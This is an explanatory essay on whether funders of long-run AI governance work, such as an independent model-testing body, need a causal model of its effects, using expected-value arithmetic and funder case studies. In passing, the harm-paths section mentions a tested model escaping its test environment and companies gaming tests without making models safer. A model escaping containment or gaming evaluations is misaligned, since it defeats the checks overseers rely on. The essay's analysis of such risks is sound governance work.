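# Does AI governance and infrastructure work need a traceable causal chain to its long-run outcomes?

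## What the question asks and the terms it needs

AI governance consists of the norms, laws, institutions and decisions that determine how people build and use artificial intelligence. Foundations, governments and AI companies all fund efforts to improve it. Some of those efforts deal with present uses of AI, such as surveillance or automated hiring. Others are meant to make an AI catastrophe less likely, or to build institutions that will still matter when AI systems are far more capable. Funders of this longer-term work can seldom trace the steps from what they pay for to the outcome they want, and people who work on the subject disagree about how serious a fault this is.

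Suppose a foundation receives a request for $1 million to set up an organization, independent of any AI company, that would test advanced AI models. Its staff would check whether a new model can, for instance, help somebody design a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and they would report the results to companies and governments. The applicants know which models they will test next year and who will read the reports. They can say very little about the situation in twenty years, because nobody knows which companies will then build the leading models, what those models will be able to do, or which officials will have authority over them. The question is whether the foundation should fund the organization when nobody can say which decision its tests will eventually affect.

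Real funders face much the same choice. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen explain how Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, spends money on AI risk. They value tests of advanced models because tests give "visibility" into what AI can do, which should help companies, civil society and governments make better-informed decisions. This rationale doesn't specify which decisions the tests would inform.

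### Governance work, infrastructure and theories of change

Governance work is any effort to shape the norms, laws, institutions and decisions described above. Examples include drafting a clause for a bill, training civil servants and persuading a company to change its release procedure. Some of this work creates infrastructure, meaning lasting resources that people can use in many later decisions, such as standards, reporting systems, trained experts and evaluation bodies, including the testing body. A campaign against one bill usually doesn't create infrastructure, since it leaves little for anyone else to use after the vote.

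A theory of change is an explicit account of how activities lead through intermediate results to a goal, including the assumptions at each step. The Center for Theory of Change's *What is Theory of Change?* describes the method as filling in the "missing middle" between a programme's activities and its goals. The planner works backwards from the long-term goal, identifying the conditions it requires and the earlier conditions those require, before choosing activities.

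For the testing body, the exercise goes roughly like this. The goal is that no AI model causes a catastrophe. For that, somebody with authority over a dangerous model must hold it back or repair it in time, so they must know of the danger and believe the report. That requires testers with skill, access to the model and a reputation for honesty, which the $1 million would help to provide. Every step depends on an assumption: companies grant access, the tests catch the danger, the person in charge acts on bad news. The account is complete except that it doesn't specify who this person is, what office they hold or when they would act. Much of the disagreement is about how much that omission matters.

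An intermediate goal is a nearer result that people pursue because they think it makes good long-run outcomes more likely. The *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, by the think tank Rethink Priorities, places such goals between a general aim, like reducing the risk of an AI disaster, and a particular intervention. Its comparable example from global health is developing better or cheaper malaria vaccines. In AI governance, making independent testing of leading models routine would be an intermediate goal, and founding a particular testing body would be an intervention that serves it. In October and November 2022, Rethink Priorities asked 229 people whom it considered knowledgeable how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and received 107 responses. The length of the list suggests how open the choice was. Two years earlier, Luke Muehlhauser's *Our AI governance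 grantmaking so far* had acknowledged that Open Philanthropy had no concrete list of goals worth supporting, because the funder's expectations about their later effects kept changing.

Often the difficulty lies in a goal's sign, that is, whether its overall effect is good or bad, as distinct from how large it is. Muehlhauser's example is tighter regulation in the United States and Europe, which might reduce catastrophic risk or might increase it by handing an advantage to states with lower safety standards. Doubt of this kind has a price, which shows up in expected value: the average value of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose, with Open Philanthropy, that a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and a 60% chance of producing nothing:

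0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 0 = 40 units, or one unit for every $25,000.

Now turn a third of the chance of nothing into a chance of doing 100 units of harm:

0.4 × 100 + 0.2 × (−100) + 0.4 × 0 = 20 units, or one unit for every $50,000.

Success is as likely as before and twice as likely as harm, but the grant is worth half as much. A funder can tolerate many grants that achieve nothing, but fewer that cause harm.

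### Steps and paths

A causal chain is a sequence of steps by which somebody expects an action to produce an outcome. In governance work, one action can often lead to the same outcome through several separate chains, each of which is called a causal path.

*Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum (a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as they can), distinguishes the number of steps between an action and its outcome from the number of paths connecting them. Handing out bed nets saves lives along one path with few steps (people receive the nets, install them and sleep protected from mosquitoes). Promoting peace could lower the risk of human extinction along countless long paths. A plan may also have many steps but only one path, or many paths of a step or two each. Some writers therefore call an action direct or indirect according to its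 steps, and narrow or broad according to its paths.

Both counts depend on which outcome is meant. Wiblin (2015), in *What is a broad intervention and what is a narrow intervention*, gives the Against Malaria Foundation, a charity that pays for bed nets, as an example of what people typically call *broad*, because the goal he attaches to it is general human empowerment. That outcome is further off than preventing malaria, and a child who survives the disease can contribute to it in many ways. Similarly, the testing body's work is direct and narrow if the outcome is that a certain company learns of a flaw before it releases a model, but indirect and, one hopes, broad if the outcome is the state of the world in twenty years.

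The boundaries between steps are also unclear. Wiblin's rule of thumb is to count something as a step only if it is less than 99% likely to happen. He concedes that a planner can still lump several events together or split one into five, so the number of steps in a chain shouldn't be treated as a measurement.

The shape of the whole plan is more informative. Wiblin observes that most plans combine narrow and broad stretches. For example, lobbying for a better education policy requires a change in the law, after which the benefits may spread in many directions. For the testing body, the narrow stretch is access, because nearly every path depends on companies letting the testers examine their models. Once they do, a finding might lead a company to delay a release or a legislature to write a rule, and a former tester might recognise the same danger years later in a government job. Because these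 paths share the narrow stretch, a harmful step there spoils all of them.

In a reply to Wiblin, Owen Cotton-Barratt is most suspicious of plans with many steps and a single path, because one mistake in the reasoning can make the whole plan fail. He would also hold direct and narrow work to a higher standard of proof, because proof is easier to get for such work. This is sensible, but the backers of a broad, indirect project still need to give some reason to expect good from it, even if they are excused from providing proof that is hard to get.

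### Four things a demand for a causal chain can mean

If a sceptical trustee of the foundation asks to see the causal chain, she could be asking for any of four things, and an answer that provides one may not provide the others.

The least demanding request is for a plausible mechanism, meaning an account in which each step could happen for reasons people understand. The theory of change sketched above supplies one. Funders commonly ask for this much. For example, Coefficient Giving listed theory of change first among the criteria in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026 and covered model evaluations and third-party audits. It also asked whether a project has a "plausible strategy" for reducing catastrophic risk.

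Identifying a mechanism is not enough to justify a belief about sign. The testers might warn that a model is dangerous, leading a careful company to delay it, while a careless competitor takes the customers and uses the revenue to build something worse. Or the tests might be poor and find nothing, and the clean report might reassure a regulator who would otherwise have looked harder. Each of these stories is about as plausible as the hopeful one. Under a separate heading, Coefficient Giving asks whether applicants have identified the significant downside risks and can rank them by scale and likelihood. The trustee might also have grounds for a belief about sign with only a vague idea of the mechanism. If she had seen independent testing do good in several other dangerous industries, she could reasonably expect it to do good here.

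She may also want an estimate of size. Someone can be fairly sure that testing lowers the risk of catastrophe but have no idea whether it does so by one chance in a thousand or one in a billion. That millionfold difference is enough to determine whether the money would do more good elsewhere. Coefficient Giving's cost-effectiveness criterion concerns only whether the budget is reasonable for the project's goals and planned activities, so an applicant can address it without estimating how much the project lowers the risk of catastrophe.

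The remaining use for a traced chain is to prove afterwards that the work made the difference, but such a chain can exaggerate the work's effect. Open Philanthropy begins its account of AI governance with the break-up of the Soviet Union in 1991. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations funded a task force, which produced a report by Ash Carter and others on the control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal. Carnegie's president arranged for them to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the senators introduced the bill that led to the Cooperative Threat Reduction Program, which by 2013 had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. Nunn later spoke of the report's "astounding effect".

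Few grants can be traced so clearly to their results. But a note to the same article quotes Carter's later account that the two senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme when he came to brief them. Every link in the chain is documented, yet it remains uncertain how different things would have been without the report. The case was also chosen because it ended well.

There can be proof that work made a difference even if nobody foresaw the mechanism. Suppose that in ten years a company withdraws a model, and its internal emails show that it did so because of a report from the testing body. The trustee then has good evidence that the testing body made a difference, in a way the application didn't predict. She still has to ask whether the withdrawal made the following decades better or worse, which is again the question of sign.

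### Why the long run is harder than ordinary policy

Sponsors of ordinary policy have more evidence to work with. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), its guidance on evaluation, tells departments to ask beforehand how a policy should work and whether they can pilot it, then whether it is working as intended, and at the end whether it worked, by how much and at what cost. An "impact evaluation" tests what changed, by how much, and how far the policy accounts for the change. For example, a department that pilots a job-training scheme in ten towns can compare them with ten others after two years and adjust the scheme.

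The foundation has no such comparison for its long-run aim, because it can't observe what would have happened if it had declined to pay. Feedback will come late, if at all. If twenty years pass without a catastrophe, the foundation won't be able to tell whether the tests prevented one or there was none to prevent. A catastrophe wouldn't settle the matter either, because the testing body might still have made it less likely.

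The outcome will also have many causes. In *AI Governance*, an essay on how research in the field can have an effect, Dafoe (2020) notes that the impacts of technology may be "diffuse, uncertain, delayed", and compares the control of AI with the control of nuclear weapons. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1913 and, in Dafoe's account, helped the physicist Leo Szilard and others to see in advance that such weapons would need global control. When governments attempted this in 1945 and 1946, the result depended on espionage, bargaining over Eastern Europe, business interest in nuclear energy and the quirks of a few decision-makers. It is hard to see what evidence could show how much Wells contributed to that result. A school reform also takes decades to show its full effects, so the difference from ordinary policy is one of degree, though it is large.

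### The main answers

Some people think a funder should write down a causal model, with its probabilities and possible harms, before paying for this kind of work. Dafoe justifies governance research largely by the assets it creates, such as insight, credibility and competent advisers, which can later help whoever makes the important decisions. Others appeal to how long the effects last. GovAI, in *Emerging Institutions for AI Governance*, describes much of the work as preparation for a "constitutional moment", an opportunity to create institutions that will shape decisions for a long time. Planners who distrust forecasts look for options that perform acceptably across many possible futures, even if those options aren't the best in any of them. Some philosophers object that consequences nobody can weigh, or nobody has thought of, could undermine any long-run justification. There is also a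 more practical dispute in AI policy about how much evidence a government should have before it acts. Finally, a funder can ignore the long run and pay for the testing body because it might catch a dangerous model next year.

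## What a causal model of governance work shows and when it is needed

The theory of change sketched above for the testing body worked backwards from its goal, that no AI model causes a catastrophe, to the money and staff. A causal model of the long-run effect must also include the condition that the changed decision still makes a difference when the danger arrives.

This makes a chain of eight links when read forwards. For each link, the planner writes down what has to happen and what evidence available before the foundation pays could show whether it is likely to happen.

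| Link | What has to happen | Evidence available beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The body has enough money to last until it has a reputation | Commitments from other funders |
| Staff | It hires people who can test advanced models | Candidates who have agreed to join |
| Access | Leading companies let the testers examine models before release | A signed agreement |
| Findings | The tests detect a real danger | Trials on a model with a planted flaw |
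| Attention | Somebody with authority over the model sees the finding in time | Companies and officials who have asked for reports |
| Belief | She trusts it | Her treatment of earlier outside tests |
| Decision | She does something she wouldn't otherwise have done | Similar cases in other industries |
| Lasting effect | Later competitors, governments and models don't cancel the difference | Very little |

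There is less evidence for the lower rows of the table. The applicants can produce an access agreement, but the last three rows concern people who may not yet hold office. A foundation that considers only what it can verify may therefore approve a well-run organization whose reports change nothing.

### The arithmetic of chains and paths

Suppose each link has an 80% chance of holding once the links before it have held. The chance that all eight hold is

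0.8⁸ ≈ 0.17, or about 17%.

If each link has a 90% chance of holding, the whole chain has a 43% chance, and at 70% per link it has a 6% chance. Nobody can tell whether an unknown official in 2040 has a 70% or an 80% chance of believing a report, so the total is not a measurement. It is more useful for comparing links. If access has only a 20% chance and the other links have 80% each, the whole chain has a 4% chance. Raising access to 80% would quadruple that, which is more than improving any other single link could do.

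The sum is different when an action can reach its outcome by several causal paths, because then only one of them has to succeed. Imagine ten ways in which a finding might prevent a catastrophe, each with a 5% chance and each independent of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is one minus the chance that all ten fail:

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40, or about 40%.

This is the attraction of broad work. Ten long shots together come to something respectable. But the testing body's paths are not independent, because nearly all of them start from access to the models. If the chance of access is 50%, and the 5% figures assume that the testers have it, the total falls to 0.5 × 0.40, or about 20%. (If the 5% figures already allow for the risk of being refused, each path has a 10% chance once access is secure, and the total is about 33%. People who make such estimates should say which they mean.)

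Extra money also helps most when spent on the shared link. Raising the chance of access from 50% to 60% increases the total chance from 20% to 24%. Doubling the chance of one of the ten paths, from 5% to 10%, increases it to less than 22%.

### How long lists of steps mislead

Eight individually likely links came to only 17%, and that estimate may be low partly because of the method. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, first posted on Facebook in early 2016, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objects to the practice of listing stages, giving each a probability and multiplying. His main example is a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015, Silver named six stages Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican presidential nomination, gave him a 50% chance at each, and arrived at about 2%. By the time Yudkowsky wrote, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures implied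 a 25% chance of passing the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such outcomes, gave him 74%.

Yudkowsky mainly objects that people use the wrong probabilities. The probability of a late stage should assume that every earlier stage went well, and a candidate who has survived four stages is evidently stronger than most people thought. He argues that even forecasters who know this rule revise their estimates too little when they only imagine the early successes. They also overlook ways around a stage. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later version of the argument on an explanatory website, points out that Trump won enough delegates in Silver's fifth stage to avoid the convention fight that was supposed to be the sixth. Finally, people are reluctant to give extreme probabilities, so anyone can make a proposal look hopeless by adding enough stages.

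The complaint about conditional probabilities applies with some force to the testing body, because its links probably stand or fall together. Suppose there is an even chance that companies and governments will welcome outside testing or resent it. If they welcome it, each link holds 95% of the time, and if they resent it, 65%. Each link considered alone still has an 80% chance. But the chance that the whole chain holds is

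0.5 × 0.95⁸ + 0.5 × 0.65⁸ ≈ 0.35,

which is twice what the foundation gets by multiplying the averages. Success at one link can also make a later one less likely. A company might let the testers in only on condition that it approves everything they publish, in which case access comes at the expense of attention.

Multiplying probabilities is valid as long as each is conditional on the ones before it, so Yudkowsky's advice never to reason this way goes too far. His other example was Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, the freezing of dead people in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman, replying in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), took him to be describing a way to "screw up predictive modeling", and at least one reader thought Kaufman's model didn't contain the errors. Another reader quoted a participant in the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament, who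 remembered its best forecasters using the technique all the time. This recollection doesn't measure the technique's accuracy, but it counts against a total ban. A foundation can get most of the benefit of Yudkowsky's warning by estimating the probability of each link given that the earlier links hold, and by merging links it can't judge separately.

Backers of broad projects are prone to the reverse mistake. TFD's EA Forum post *Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* argues that listing many alternative ways for something to happen leads to overestimates when each gets too high a probability. According to TFD, people seldom write the numbers down. They call the case "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough, and the overestimate stays implicit. If the true chance of each of the ten paths above is 1%, and the foundation puts down 5% because 1% feels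 too dismissive, it will believe in a 40% chance of success when the real figure is under 10%.

### Harmful paths

Both mistakes concern the chance that the work helps, but leaving out the ways it could do harm is a worse mistake. Besides helping a careless rival or falsely reassuring a regulator, the testing body could hire away the few people inside the companies who would have caught the same flaws earlier. Published results could show malicious users which models are worth stealing, and a test of hacking skill can turn into a real intrusion if the model gets out of the test environment. Influencing many decisions doesn't protect an organization from this problem, because it could make any of them worse. Five independent harmful paths, each with a 5% chance of occurring, give a 23% chance of at least one harm.

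Suppose the foundation, having thought about all this, puts the chance of reducing the risk of catastrophe at 20% and the chance of increasing it by the same amount at 15%. If each outcome is worth 100 units, one way or the other, the grant is worth

0.20 × 100 − 0.15 × 100 = 5 units.

Leaving out the harmful paths would have given an answer of 20 units, four times as much. If one more conversation persuades the staff that harm is 20% likely, or that help is only 15% likely, the estimated net benefit falls to zero. Few people could defend a difference of five percentage points in a judgement of this kind.

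The answer is fragile because help and harm are about equally large and equally likely. If the harm were only a fifth as large as the benefit, the grant would be worth 17 units. The foundation could then be badly wrong about the probability of harm and still be right that the grant has positive expected value, because the grant would be worth 20 − 16 = 4 units even if every outcome other than success were harmful. So estimating how bad the harm could be may be more useful than estimating the chance of success more precisely.

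The best reason to require a causal model is that people can tell a hopeful story about almost any governance project, and results on long-run effects won't arrive in time to correct it. A funder who hasn't looked for ways a project could do harm has little reason to believe its net effect is positive, however good the applicants are. Looking for them also tends to reveal which fact determines whether the net effect is good or bad. For the testing body, that fact may be what regulators do after a clean report, or who gains when a company delays a release.

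People usually decide better when they know more, so a defender of the testing body can reasonably presume that its findings improve decisions. But this presumption covers only part of the causal chain. A person who reads an accurate finding will probably choose better *for her own purposes*, and if she runs a company that is racing a competitor, those purposes may differ from what is good for the world.

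### How far specialists agreed

People who work on AI governance have disagreed about whether particular goals would help or harm. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, spent hundreds of hours over several years discussing possible goals with other experienced people in the field. In *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (2021), he reported "very little consensus on which intermediate goals are net-positive to pursue". They didn't even agree on whether faster or slower progress in AI would make an existential catastrophe less likely. That disagreement alone makes the sign of the testing body's effect uncertain, since a tester can delay a release.

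This is one person's impression of private conversations, without a count of how many people held each view. He also suggested that some of the disagreement might arise because there were more veterans, and so more views, than before. Still, he had good reason to want clear goals, because he was struggling to find enough good grants and named the lack of clarity as one of the main obstacles. The others he named were a shortage of people who shared his concern for the long-run future and the difficulty of turning the big strategic questions into research projects that others could carry out.

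Muehlhauser kept making grants. Open Philanthropy funded research into how AI might develop and which goals were worth pursuing. It supported the few goals its staff had come to think were clearly good, such as particular lines of research on making AI systems do what their designers want, and wider awareness of how hard it is to be sure that a complex AI system is safe. It also funded scholarships and professional networks to build the field, and training and advice for people who might later influence how AI turns out.

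Muehlhauser's experience supports the demand for a model less than it may seem to. The disagreement shows that it is often unclear whether pursuing a goal would do good or harm, which is a reason to examine the question closely. But he and several others had tried for years to settle which goals were good, and he wasn't sure the field understood the question much better afterwards. The answers depended on many factors, and only a few had been studied in depth. If experts can't produce a persuasive long-run model after years of work, a funder who demands one from every applicant will mostly receive invented ones.

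Open Philanthropy commissioned the Rethink Priorities survey to make some progress on this. The survey asked respondents how they would feel about funding for the 53 possible goals and what their "theory of victory" was, meaning the main plan by which humanity could manage the arrival of transformative AI and get lasting good outcomes. Respondents could also suggest further goals, and they estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI and when transformative AI would arrive. The response rate was 47%. Everyone who received the survey was chosen for their knowledge of long-run AI governance, so the answers don't represent AI experts in general.

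The public announcement of March 2023 gives no figures on the spread of answers, so it can't be used to check Muehlhauser's impression, although the survey was a natural way to do so. Rethink Priorities put a summary in a folder that readers needed permission to open, on condition that they followed its rules about sharing. In July 2023 it opened the folder to anyone with the link but kept the rules.

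A survey from the same year found much more agreement on a different question, which was what the companies developing the most advanced AI should do. GovAI researchers sent 50 statements on this to 92 experts from AI companies, universities and civil society. *Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) reports that 51 people replied and that, on average, they agreed with every statement. *New Survey*, a summary of the results by Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, lists third-party model audits among the practices with overwhelming support. This is good news for the testing body, but an expert can think that a company should admit outside testers and still doubt that a foundation will make the next twenty years safer by paying for them.

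### What funders say now

These accounts describe the field between 2021 and 2023. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025), and its staff now write with far more confidence about what is missing. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a post that one of them published in spring 2026, refers to dozens of new projects that they think somebody needs to start. Examples include a scorecard for AI companies, technology for verifying agreements, and "additional specialized third-party auditors", which closely matches the testing body. For such projects, the staff identify a gap, look for a founder and help the new organization start. In 2021 a lack of goals held up funding, but according to the post, the constraint in 2026 is a lack of staff to investigate grants.

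Grantmaking has also become larger and faster. In Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the head of the programme expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety this year, up from $168 million in 2024. A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides its main investigator, and the organization approved one initial grant of $10 million twelve days after the first conversation. Its reasons are that transformative AI may arrive within a few years and that new organizations need time to grow before more philanthropic money arrives. These are reasons to decide quickly, but they don't make it any clearer whether a grant will do good or harm in the long run.

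It isn't clear, then, whether the specialists have resolved their old disagreement or decided they can't wait any longer to resolve it. In its recent call for proposals on AI governance, Coefficient Giving still named better "strategic clarity" as an aim of the research it wanted. Applicants needed to do little modelling at the first stage. They were to spend no more than an hour on the form, and staff mainly judged their theory of change, record and strategic judgement. Fuller scrutiny of possible harms came at the next stage. In the comments on the post about grantmakers, one reader called the funder's old grant to OpenAI "fairly terrible" in hindsight and asked for public reflection on what had gone wrong. The reader gave no argument for this verdict, but the example explains why a few people want more of the reasoning about harm written down.

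Other organizations have moved towards practical questions too. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), GovAI assumes a transformation by AI and asks how people in power can steer it, which is a question about intermediate goals. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, plans in its *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) to make sure "more systematically" that research leads to action. Rethink Priorities reports mostly on its 2025 output and the immediate effects, because its ultimate impact is complex to measure. The theory of change in the European AI & Society Fund's *Strategy 2026-2030* has a different goal, which is to loosen large technology companies' hold on AI. It starts with grants to experts and advocates, who are then meant to shape the debate, set the policy agenda and secure accountability. All four organizations are more specific about the steps closest to the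 funding than about the last row of the table.

### Two attempts at an explicit model

A few people have tried to go beyond a list of causal links. In 2026 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme, built a system dynamics model of how governments might come to restrain or pause AI development. Such a model consists of quantities that accumulate, flows that raise or lower them, and settings the user can change. A computer simulates how the quantities develop over time. These models have an advantage over a chain because they can include loops, in which an effect strengthens or weakens its own cause.

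In the team's model, more capable AI brings investment and better research tools, which make AI more capable still. It also causes harm and alarm, which lead to public grievance and then to regulation that slows development. Activists speed up the process that leads from harm to regulation, and companies with money at stake obstruct it. More capable AI also gives safety researchers better tools and more advanced systems to study, so slower progress has drawbacks as well as benefits. This is one source of the disagreement that Muehlhauser described.

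The route from a new capability to a new rule turned out to have many steps, each with some loss and delay. From this the team inferred that a modest transparency law could matter more than it appears to, if it lets governments respond much faster to the next incident. A smaller companion model gave a sharper result about when restraint can catch up with growth. One pair of equations that behaves in the way the team describes uses the gap *G* between AI capability *C* and the strength of the limits on it, *L*:

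growth of *C* = *a* × *G*, and growth of *L* = *c* × *G*, so growth of *G* = (*a* − *c*) × *G*.

Here *a* is the rate at which the gap leads to further capability, and *c* is the rate at which it leads to new limits. When *c* is larger than *a*, the gap shrinks and capability levels off. When they are equal, capability grows linearly, and when *c* is smaller, it grows exponentially. The initial gap affects only the timing and the level at which growth stops. The long-run case for the testing body is that it raises *c* by making dangers visible sooner. In this model, though, raising *c* may only postpone the problem if *c* stays below *a*.

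However, nobody has measured *a* or *c*, and the larger model is untested. The team postponed the standard check of varying the settings across reasonable ranges to see whether the results hold. When the simulation produced an outcome the team found implausible, they reconsidered the logic behind it. That is a fair way to find mistakes, but it means a plausible result is no evidence for the model. The team claims little for the forecasts and values the work mainly because having to turn assumptions into numbers made them uncomfortable with ones they hadn't noticed before.

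Paz (2025), in *From Educational Analytics to AI Governance*, proposes that governance bodies specify a causal model for each kind of harm they want to prevent, such as discrimination or a safety failure, whereas the AI Safety Camp team modelled the whole system. The bodies would state how the harm arises, where in the chain governance can act, how the effects differ between settings, and what evidence could decide between rival causal accounts. For example, an AI hiring tool might disadvantage some applicants because its training data is biased, in which case rules about the model alone won't be enough, or because it automates what the employer was already doing, in which case better data will change little. The regulator has to know what observation would distinguish these causes before it chooses a rule.

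Paz, an engineer at a university in Argentina, derives the idea from his work on why engineering students drop out. First-semester marks predicted dropout well but were a poor target for intervention, because they mostly reflected preparation before university. A rule about students' formal standing itself caused harm, which the university could remove. In his simulations, some combinations of reforms kept struggling students enrolled for longer without helping them graduate, which a university would have missed if it had tracked only the path by which the reforms were meant to work.

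The evidence requirement is the most useful part of the proposal when applied to the testing body. If the hopeful account is right, companies will repair models after a bad result, and regulators will keep asking questions after a good one. If testing does harm, companies will learn to pass the tests without making their models safer, and regulators will relax. The foundation could look for either pattern within a few years. The proposal also counts against the simple chain of eight links. Paz expects companies to reorganise around any rule, for example by splitting a system into parts that are each too small to fall under it, and a chain with fixed probabilities can't represent that.

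But the proposal is a template that no governance body has used. Paz acknowledges that his evidence comes from engineering programmes at one university, and that he has a stake in the argument because he designed the educational method and advocates its transfer. Comparable data on how AI companies respond to rules don't yet exist. A university can observe thousands of students over several years, whereas there are only a handful of leading AI companies. His findings on dropout give reason to expect that causal analysis will sometimes overturn an obvious plan, but they can't show that anybody could do the analysis for AI in time to use it.

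### When a model repays its cost

Building a model takes time, so it is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. The grant discussed earlier had a 20% chance of helping and a 15% chance of equal harm. Suppose these figures are averages over two situations that the foundation thinks are equally likely. If regulators stay alert after a clean report, the chances are 30% and 5%, and the grant is worth 25 units. If they relax, the chances are 10% and 25%, and the grant is worth −15 units. The average is 5 units, as before.

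If a study revealed whether regulators would stay alert, the foundation could make the grant only if they would. Its expected gain would then be 0.5 × 25 = 12.5 units instead of 5. The study would be worth waiting for unless the delay destroyed more than 60% of the grant's value.

Real studies are less reliable. If this one gives the right answer 70% of the time, the grant is worth 0.7 × 25 + 0.3 × (−15) = 13 units after an encouraging result and −3 after a discouraging one, so the foundation funds it only after an encouraging result. That happens half the time, for an expected gain of 6.5 units, slightly more than the 5 expected without the study. At 60% reliability the study is worthless, because the grant would still be worth 1 unit after a discouraging result and the foundation would fund it whatever the study found.

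Muehlhauser's experience suggests that research into distant effects is often worthless, in which case requiring a model of the state of AI in 2046 would only cause delay. Research into the nearer ways the grant could do harm is more useful. The foundation can find out in a few weeks whether companies will insist on approving what the testers publish. It can also ask regulators what they would do with a clean report, and study how officials in aviation or medicine have treated outside inspections. Any of these findings could change the foundation's judgment of the grant from good to bad, or lead to a better contract.

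How much causal modelling to do also depends on the size of the grant and how easily the foundation can stop. Learning whether the work helps or harms is worth a hundred times as much for a $100 million programme as for a $1 million grant with the same odds, while the study may cost about the same. If the foundation can withdraw after a year without leaving damage, it can start with a rough model and correct it. A body is much harder to remove once governments have passed laws that require its approval, so it is better to look for harmful paths before then.

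## Building capacity for decisions that cannot yet be foreseen

The argument from capacity replaces the lower rows of the causal chain with a more general expectation that important decisions about AI will come, and that the people who make them will do better if they have good advice and sound information. Capacity here means the knowledge, skill, credibility, connections and institutions that people can use in decisions nobody has yet foreseen. For example, somebody in government will probably need people who know how to test AI models in 2046, even though we can't say which official will read the testing body's reports.

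### Assets now, decisions later

Dafoe's version of the argument is a two-stage "asset-decision" model. Researchers create assets, and someone with power later uses them to make an important decision well. That person might be an AI researcher, activist, chief executive, general, diplomat or head of state. The assets he lists are technical solutions, strategic insights, a shared perception of the risks, a more cooperative outlook, and competent advisers with good motives, along with the credibility, authority and connections that get them heard.

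People disagree about which of these assets deserve funding. Dafoe describes a "product model" in which research is valuable mainly because it answers a specific question. Research on COVID-19 vaccines fits this model, since funders could foresee what a usable vaccine would be worth. Dafoe thinks researchers help keep the model popular because a concrete story wins grants and their careers depend on publications.

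His alternative is the field-building model, which counts what a project leaves behind as well as its findings. Suppose the foundation pays a small group for two years to study how governments could verify a limit on AI training. By the end, the group has written a report and understands the subject better than the report can convey. An arms inspector it consulted has begun to work on AI, and officials have learned whom to call. A junior member has shown that she is good at this work, so a ministry can hire her with some confidence.

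Dafoe estimates that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research comes from assets other than the research product. He puts the share lower for technical AI safety research, though still above half. These are personal judgements. He gives no calculation, and it is hard to see how one could compare the value of a useful acquaintance with that of a useful report. When he wrote the essay, he was also leading GovAI, which trains AI governance researchers, so he could see these benefits closely but also had a reason to rate them highly.

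If he is right, a funder who looks only at the report sees 20 units of value in a typical project worth 100. This can change which project looks best if some projects produce more other assets, relative to their reports, than others do. For example, a consultancy might write a report worth 30 units and leave behind contacts and experience worth 10, while a university group might write a report worth 20 and leave behind assets worth 80. The group's project is then worth 100 units in total and the consultancy's 40, even though the consultancy wrote the better report. But if other assets made up only 30% of the value of the group's project, it would be worth about 29 units, and the consultancy would be the better choice. The funder's decision can therefore depend on what share of a project's value comes from these other assets, which nobody has measured.

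Dafoe thinks most researchers should probably still concentrate on good research, and compares this with the way governments fund basic science. They often pay for it to get the trained scientists, networks and new businesses that come with it, but officials award grants mostly on the merits of the research. Likewise, people who want to become credible advisers on AI may do best to work on a real problem and let others judge the result.

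He also makes an exception for problems that have become specific and urgent and need a written solution. His extreme case is the drafting of a constitution for an important new institution, though even there he expects the drafters' unwritten knowledge to be critical. Some invented numbers show why the exception makes sense. Suppose the foundation can imagine ten equally likely situations in which governments might negotiate limits on AI. A detailed plan for one of them is worth 100 units if that situation arises and nothing otherwise, while a team of prepared advisers is worth 30 units whichever arises. The plan has an expected value of

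0.1 × 100 = 10 units,

so the team is three times as good. If events later make one situation 60% likely, a plan for it is worth 60 units and the team is still worth 30. They are equally good when the foundation is 30% confident of what is coming. A funder who knows which bill a legislature will vote on next month should therefore pay for the draft amendment.

How broad the assets should be depends on what kind of AI one expects. If a few companies may soon build a machine that can outthink everyone, Dafoe thinks it makes sense to focus on those companies and on making the machine safe. But he also takes seriously the possibility that AI will change the world more as electricity did, by affecting wages, surveillance, the balance of military power and much else. The danger would then be spread over many more scenarios, and a funder would need experts on nuclear deterrence and competition law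 as well as on AI. He favours a diverse portfolio, but concedes that it makes priorities harder to set, because a funder who gives some weight to every field has many more choices to compare.

### The attempt to control nuclear weapons

Dafoe's main historical case is the control of nuclear weapons, which Wells and Szilard thought about before anyone had built one. They were right about the problem, but they knew very little about the circumstances in which governments would try to solve it.

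Those circumstances were decisive in 1945 and 1946. The talks depended on allied agreements, American public opinion, the technical details of making and controlling atomic weapons, and the rules of the new United Nations, as well as the espionage and the bargaining over Eastern Europe mentioned earlier. Anyone drafting a plan in 1913 would have had to guess that the United States would build the bomb first, that its main rival would be a wartime ally, and that both would hold a veto in the United Nations Security Council.

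Individuals mattered too. The Acheson-Lilienthal Report of 1946 proposed putting the dangerous parts of nuclear work under an international authority. Dafoe considers it the most serious plan of the period and thinks it depended on the technical brilliance of people like Vannevar Bush and Robert Oppenheimer. General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, almost scuttled it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the American proposal to the United Nations, changed it for the worse and argued for it badly.

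Dafoe expects the control of AI to go the same way, and considers any plan written many years ahead "almost guaranteed to fail". He still thinks people should try to write one, because they learn about the complications by trying. He has found his own lessons hard to write down, but believes he could apply the most important ones to whatever situation arises. He thinks it helps to have experts on many global issues who can adapt what they know to the negotiation at hand and whom the negotiators already trust.

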